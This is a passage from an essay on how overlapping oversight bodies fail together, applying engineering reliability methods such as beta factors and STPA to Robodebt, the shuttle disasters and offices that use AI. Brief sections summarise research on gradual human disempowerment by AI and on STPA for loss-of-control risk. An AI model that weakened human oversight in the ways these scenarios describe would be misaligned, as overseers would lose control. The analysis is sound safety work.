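Some of Bunn's replies to Sagan describe how adding people can make each person more effective. Guards at some American plants said that they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might give them a reason to stay. It also allows a plant to require two people for critical tasks, so that no insider acts alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among 20 probably would not. Similarly, tribunal staff who have too little time to read any file properly may do better work once another body takes some of the cases.

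Clear responsibility matters too. In their survey of the American legal debate, Freeman and Rossi (2012) cite Jason Marisam's view that two agencies given the same job by Congress most often abdicate responsibility. They also give an example of overlap working as insurance, in which one agency fails to enforce safety rules on an offshore oil rig and a Coast Guard inspection then finds that the rig does not meet international standards. The Coast Guard inspectors have their own task and standards, so they have less reason to assume that someone else has done the work. A newspaper's incentives are also less likely to weaken, because it gains little from an error that the ombudsman finds first.

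Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy", which suggests that agencies duplicate each other's work. They recommend that agencies coordinate through consultation, formal agreements or joint policymaking. In the example of the two officials, agreeing on who would read carefully was enough to make the pair better than one person. But coordination can create a coupling factor, such as a joint manual. It seems safer for the agency and the tribunal to agree on who must check what, and to let each decide how to do its own checks.

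Li (2019) argues that legislators or other principals should supervise competition between agencies rather than let it run freely, as they might with private firms. She adds that overlap may have different effects in law enforcement than in granting permits. That would fit the trade-off in Heimann's work, since a second enforcer adds another chance to catch an offence, while a second licensing office adds another chance of wrongly refusing an applicant.

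### Letting effort vary in the calculation

For routine errors, such as an overlooked letter, an analyst can still use the formulas engineers use for pumps. But the miss rate in those formulas must be the rate when each check's staff know about the other checks, which may be higher than when they work alone. The illustrative table below shows how high that rate could go before a group of checks did worse than one careful check that misses 20% of errors.

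| | Independent | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 45% | 39% | 30% |
| Four checks | 67% | 55% | 33% |

Four independent checks could each miss two thirds of all errors and together still catch as many as the single careful check. With a beta factor of 0.6, each could miss at most one third. Shirking is therefore most dangerous where checks already share a model or a file, because the other checks are less likely to catch what a careless reviewer misses.

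None of these writers studied AI. The closest evidence comes from the trials in which doctors and law students deferred to some of an AI's wrong answers. Those trials suggest that a tool can affect a reviewer's judgement much as a colleague might. But they did not vary whether anyone else would review the case afterwards, so they cannot show whether an official who uses AI becomes less careful after learning that a tribunal will check the decision.

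An office could test this by planting errors in cases, then telling some reviewers that another body will see the case and others that they are the last check. Bunn proposes a similar test for guards, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He wants people outside the guard force to design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also notes that guards know when these exercises are happening, which probably makes them shirk less than usual. An office would get a more realistic result by mixing the planted cases into ordinary work.

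## Institutional failures that resist a failure rate

A planted error is a good test because the person who planted it knows the right answer. Judges and editors often face questions that are harder to settle, and some people inside an institution may not want the answer known. These problems make it doubtful that engineers' methods can handle the worst institutional failures. Australia's Robodebt benefits scandal illustrates most of these problems.

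The scheme used simple data matching, not AI. From 2016, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the earnings people had reported with a fortnightly average calculated from tax records, and demanded money back unless they could prove they had not been overpaid. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of such mismatches had previously led to debts. The Australian Government later acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019.

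### Disputes about what counts as a miss

By March 2019, Centrelink had raised about 500,000 debts under the scheme. It had fully waived 31,160 of them, partly waived 24,788 and reduced 57,386, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Counting only full waivers gives an error rate of 6%, while counting every change gives 23%. By the standard the court applied later that year, every debt based on averaging alone was an error. Many people never objected. Carney (2018) warned that the most vulnerable would assume Centrelink knew they owed the money.

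Engineers would reply that they also have to define failure before they count it, and that an analyst can calculate a rate for each definition. Suppose three outside judges reread 100 refusals that a tribunal upheld. All three agree that six should be overturned, two agree on another five, and only one would overturn another nine. The tribunal's miss rate is then 6%, 11% or 20%, depending on how many judges have to agree, and reporting all three rates is more informative than reporting one.

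The reply works well for errors that a document can settle, such as a lost page. On a disputed point of law, the same exercise measures only how often the tribunal disagrees with three particular judges. If the judges share the tribunal's assumptions, the rate will be low even if the tribunal is wrong. Austaxpolicy points out that neither the Ombudsman nor a parliamentary inquiry properly addressed whether Robodebt was legal. Reviewers with the same outlook would probably have found few misses. A newspaper's failure rate is even harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the stories it should have published.

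### Opponents who look for the shared weakness

A failure rate describes what happens when errors arise without regard to the checks. Someone who wants an error to survive can choose one that the checks handle badly, or interfere with the information the checks rely on. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) describes evidence that the department running robodebt withheld documents flagging that the scheme might be illegal. The Ombudsman's 2017 report listed flaws in the scheme but did not declare income averaging unlawful. The office's record in investigations where departments cooperated would have been a poor guide to its reliability in this one.

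Suppose a contractor earns a fee for each claim it refuses, and 6% of wrong refusals get past all four checks in the benefit case. If the contractor made 50 wrong refusals at random, about three would get past the checks. But the contractor can see which refusals the checks reverse. If it learns to make only the kind that gets past them, all 50 could get through, even though the 6% rate was correct for random errors.

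Engineers can respond with the NRC's worst-case approach to software defects and assume that the opponent knows every shared weakness. For the Ombudsman, this means assuming that a department will hide the decisive document. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and a stronger power for the office to obtain information. A later bill included the duty, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*.

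Random inspection can make a probability estimate useful again. If an independent person decides a random 10% of refusals again from scratch and misses 20% of the errors among them, each wrong refusal has an 8% chance of being discovered. The chance of catching at least one of the contractor's 50 wrong refusals is then about 98%. These figures hold only if the contractor can neither predict which refusals will be checked nor deceive the inspector.

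Worst-case analysis works well for weaknesses already identified. It does not show how likely an attack is, so it gives managers little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

### Standards that change along with the measurements

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during the launch. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come loose, but it kept happening. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam from one part of the fuel tank came off on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA's engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, then treated each safe return as evidence for that conclusion. The board compared their experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger deviations.

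In October 2002, the largest foam strike yet damaged part of a booster. Managers classified it as less serious than earlier strikes and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. An analyst who counted only what NASA classified as anomalies could have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was in fact growing.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly see evidence that something is wrong and come to regard it as acceptable. In an office that uses AI summaries, staff might treat the first letter missing from a summary as an incident and the hundredth as a known limitation of the tool, then stop recording omissions.

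*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. According to the paper, governments and economies serve people partly because of deliberate controls, such as voting, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces that contribution, both kinds of influence could weaken without any AI system breaking its instructions. People might need more AI to review AI decisions, and oversight boards could remain in place but lose real control.

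Kulveit and colleagues expect little protection from the checks between institutions. A state can regulate companies in the public interest, but companies can also lobby the state against that interest, so influence between institutions can spread a problem as easily as correct it. In engineering terms, competitive pressure would be a common cause affecting every institution, even if no two used the same model. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that this loss of influence is hard to measure, partly because there is often no external reference point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress.

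An engineer could check for drift inside one office by keeping a fixed reference. Suppose reviewers in 2026 find 20 errors in a set of 200 old decisions. In 2031, other reviewers examine the same 200 files, without seeing the earlier results, and find eight. Because the decisions are the same, either the standard or the reviewers' attention must have changed.

That comparison can detect drift but cannot show whether the later reviewers are more careless or understand the law better. It also cannot detect drift from before 2026. For a whole society, the closest substitutes are indirect measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes. These could give a warning, but nobody could convert them into a probability that courts and newspapers will fail together.

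### Coupling through money, appointments and fear

Two bodies with different staff, models and files can still fail together if both depend on the same minister. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers called it serious.

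There were similar pressures around Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, was struck by how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. In a preface reproduced by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, she lists four checks that did nothing to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services. The news site Crikey accuses the then government of attacking the tribunal's independence. An inventory of models and hosts would not include any of this.

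An analyst can extend the inventory with rows for who funds each body, appoints its head, can dismiss its staff and supplies its evidence. If the same name appears under several bodies, those bodies belong to one common-cause group. Ghanem and Al-Bander's separate grade for who controls an auditor follows the same logic.

The extended inventory shows the link, but quantifying it is much harder. An official who decides not to object usually leaves no record, and the effect is concentrated in the few cases that powerful people care about. Suppose 1% of cases are politically costly, and each of four checks misses 90% of the errors in those cases and 5% in all others, with the misses otherwise independent. Each check then misses 5.9% of errors overall. About one error in 150 gets past all four checks, almost always in a politically costly case, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates would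 give one in 85,000. A random audit of 200 cases would include about two politically costly ones, too few to show the pattern.

### Causes that nobody has listed

In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and engineers had considered the loss of all four practically impossible, but they had not thought of volcanic ash. Downer (2009) writes in *When Failure is an Option* that the industry was so sure of its calculation that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault.

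Downer draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly connected systems will produce accidents that nobody foresees. Redundancy can make this worse because it adds parts and connections. Perrow thought the space shuttle's many backups made its behavior hard to predict, even for its designers.

A failed part can also do more harm than a missing one. In one of Downer's examples, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With these numbers, the chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they increase the risk of an explosion.

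The Canberra Times reports the royal commission's finding that the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt "did more harm than good", because defenders of the scheme could use it to deflect criticism. The formulas for β treat a check that misses an error as if it were absent, so they do not account for a check whose approval discourages other people from looking.

Engineers can answer the problem of unlisted causes better than critics sometimes allow, because a beta factor estimated from operating records includes failures that no one predicted, as long as similar failures have happened before. Downer accepts that aircraft generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, but he attributes this less to calculations about redundancy than to long experience and the rule that new aircraft must closely resemble old ones. His *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) argues that regulators can know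 the reliability of jetliners but not that of reactors.

Institutions that use AI are much further from the jetliner's position, because they have few records of joint failures and their models change quickly. A β for them would omit many causes that nobody has listed, and giving it to two decimal places would make that omission easy to forget.

### Methods that do not need a probability

Engineers who cannot estimate a probability can use *bounding values*, the lowest and highest figures that seem possible. Suppose an agency cannot estimate how often political pressure would silence its internal review, the tribunal and the ombudsman together, but believes this would happen in between 0% and 10% of wrong refusals. If a newspaper independently misses 20% of those, between 0% and 2% of all wrong refusals get past all four checks because of the pressure. If a remedy is worthwhile at both ends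 of that range, the agency does not need a better estimate, though the 10% upper limit is hard to defend.

In a *stress exercise*, staff deliberately disable or corrupt something and watch what happens. An office could work for a day without its AI tool, or give several bodies the same misleading summary of an invented case. A single exercise can show how the checks fail, even though it gives no failure rate. However, people may speak up more readily in an exercise than they would to a real minister.

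A *cause-and-defence table* sets possible shared causes beside the measures meant to stop them, which makes missing defences easy to see. This one is illustrative:

| Shared cause | Possible defence | What could defeat the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A department hides a document | The ombudsman can search the department's records | Officials never wrote the advice down |
| One minister controls several budgets | Parliament sets the ombudsman's budget for several years | The minister's party controls parliament |
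| Reviewers come to accept omissions | Outsiders re-examine a fixed set of old cases | The outsiders have come to accept them too |
| All four bodies trust an earlier investigation | Each body records what that investigation did not examine | The investigation's report is vague about its limits |

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is more ambitious. It looks for ways in which people and equipment can cause harm together even if none of them has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

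1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback they receive.
3. For each instruction, or "control action", work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
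4. Find out why each of these might happen, for example because of missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

In the benefit case, the loss is that people do not receive money they are entitled to. One hazard is that the agency keeps applying a rule after the tribunal has found it unlawful. The control action to examine is the managers' instruction to stop applying the rule.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
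|---|---|
| Not given | Managers never tell staff to stop |
| Given when it should not be | Managers withdraw a lawful rule because of one mistaken ruling |
| Given too late | Managers act after staff have refused thousands more claims |
| Stopped too soon | Managers suspend the rule, then bring it back before anyone has corrected it |

The fourth step is to ask why managers might never give the instruction. The official who handles appeals might not read the ruling, or an AI digest might record that the claimant won and leave out the reason. Something like the first happened in Robodebt, where the official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 tribunal decision that such debts were not legally enforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The department rejected the reasoning in such decisions but did not appeal. An appeal would have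 made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times.

A beta-factor calculation would miss this hazard. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people under one unlawful rule, 50 of them appeal, and the tribunal overturns all 50 refusals. The tribunal's miss rate is zero, so the calculation shows no shared misses. But the other 950 people still haven't received their money, and the agency goes on refusing others because nothing feeds the tribunal's rulings back to the people who set the rule.

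Several of the royal commission's recommendations would supply that feedback, including a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions and the publication of first-level decisions that raise significant points of law. In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) argues that legal reforms have since served individual claimants well but have not adequately addressed systemic harm.

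STPA can also help with drift. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind each safeguard and choosing a warning sign for each assumption. If the agency assumes that managers read important rulings within a month, it can check the dates. If the average delay grows from two weeks to six, the assumption has failed, even if nobody has yet traced a wrong refusal to the delay.

Engineers have begun to apply the method to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to derive a requirement that safeguards match a model's actual capabilities and that the system detect any mismatch. Under this requirement, the agency would review its checks whenever an update allowed its tool to do more. Some evidence suggests that the method is worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at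 Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably not have led to at least four major incidents had they been discovered earlier.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more. They are among the method's leading advocates, so independent evaluations would be stronger evidence. Managers given a long list of scenarios must decide which to address first, and STPA does not provide the probabilities that would help them choose.

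### The case for a rough estimate

When analysts decline to estimate β, people can still assume a value for it. A minister who says that a claimant has four separate chances to correct a mistake invites the public to multiply four small miss rates, which assumes that β is zero. There is even less evidence for zero than for a rough guess, and an explicit guess gives critics something to dispute.

The earlier illustration with four checks on one model shows how much guessing β could help. Between 1.1% and 12% of wrong refusals got past all four checks, depending on β. An analyst who guessed a β of 0.3 would predict 6%, which is wrong by a factor of about five at most. Assuming independence gives 0.16%, which is too low by a factor of about 7 to 75.

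This argument depends on the common-cause model. If varying difficulty alone explains the shared misses, the true figure could be as low as 0.35%, and the estimate that assumes independence would be closer to it than the guess. The guess still seems safer, because an agency that overestimates the risk pays for some unnecessary checking, while one that underestimates it leaves people without money.

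Even a good estimate calls for caution. Downer thinks the demand for numerical proof almost forces aircraft designers to use redundancy, even where it might increase the risk, because redundancy makes high reliability easy to demonstrate. Requiring public bodies to publish a low joint miss rate could have the same effect. An agency could comply by adding another check that looks independent on paper, or by counting only errors that its checks are good at catching.

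On balance, a rough estimate is better than none for errors that people can define and test, such as documents missing from a file. The agency should publish it as a range and list the causes it leaves out, including political pressure and deliberate concealment. It should also investigate any credible report that all four checks have failed, however unlikely the estimate makes that seem, whereas the 747's pilots had been taught to dismiss signs of a similar failure.
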